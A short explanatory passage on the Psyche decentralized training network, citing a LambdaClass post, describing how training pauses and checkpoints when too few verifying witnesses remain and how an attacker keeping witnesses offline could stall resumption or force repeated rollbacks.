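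A good checkpoint doesn't guarantee that training can continue. According to LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, Psyche pauses training and saves the model if too few participants remain to act as witnesses, who verify the results that others send. This protects the saved model, but an attacker who can keep witnesses offline can keep training from resuming. If a project rolls back to a checkpoint without removing the attacker, the attacker can repeat the damage and force another rollback.
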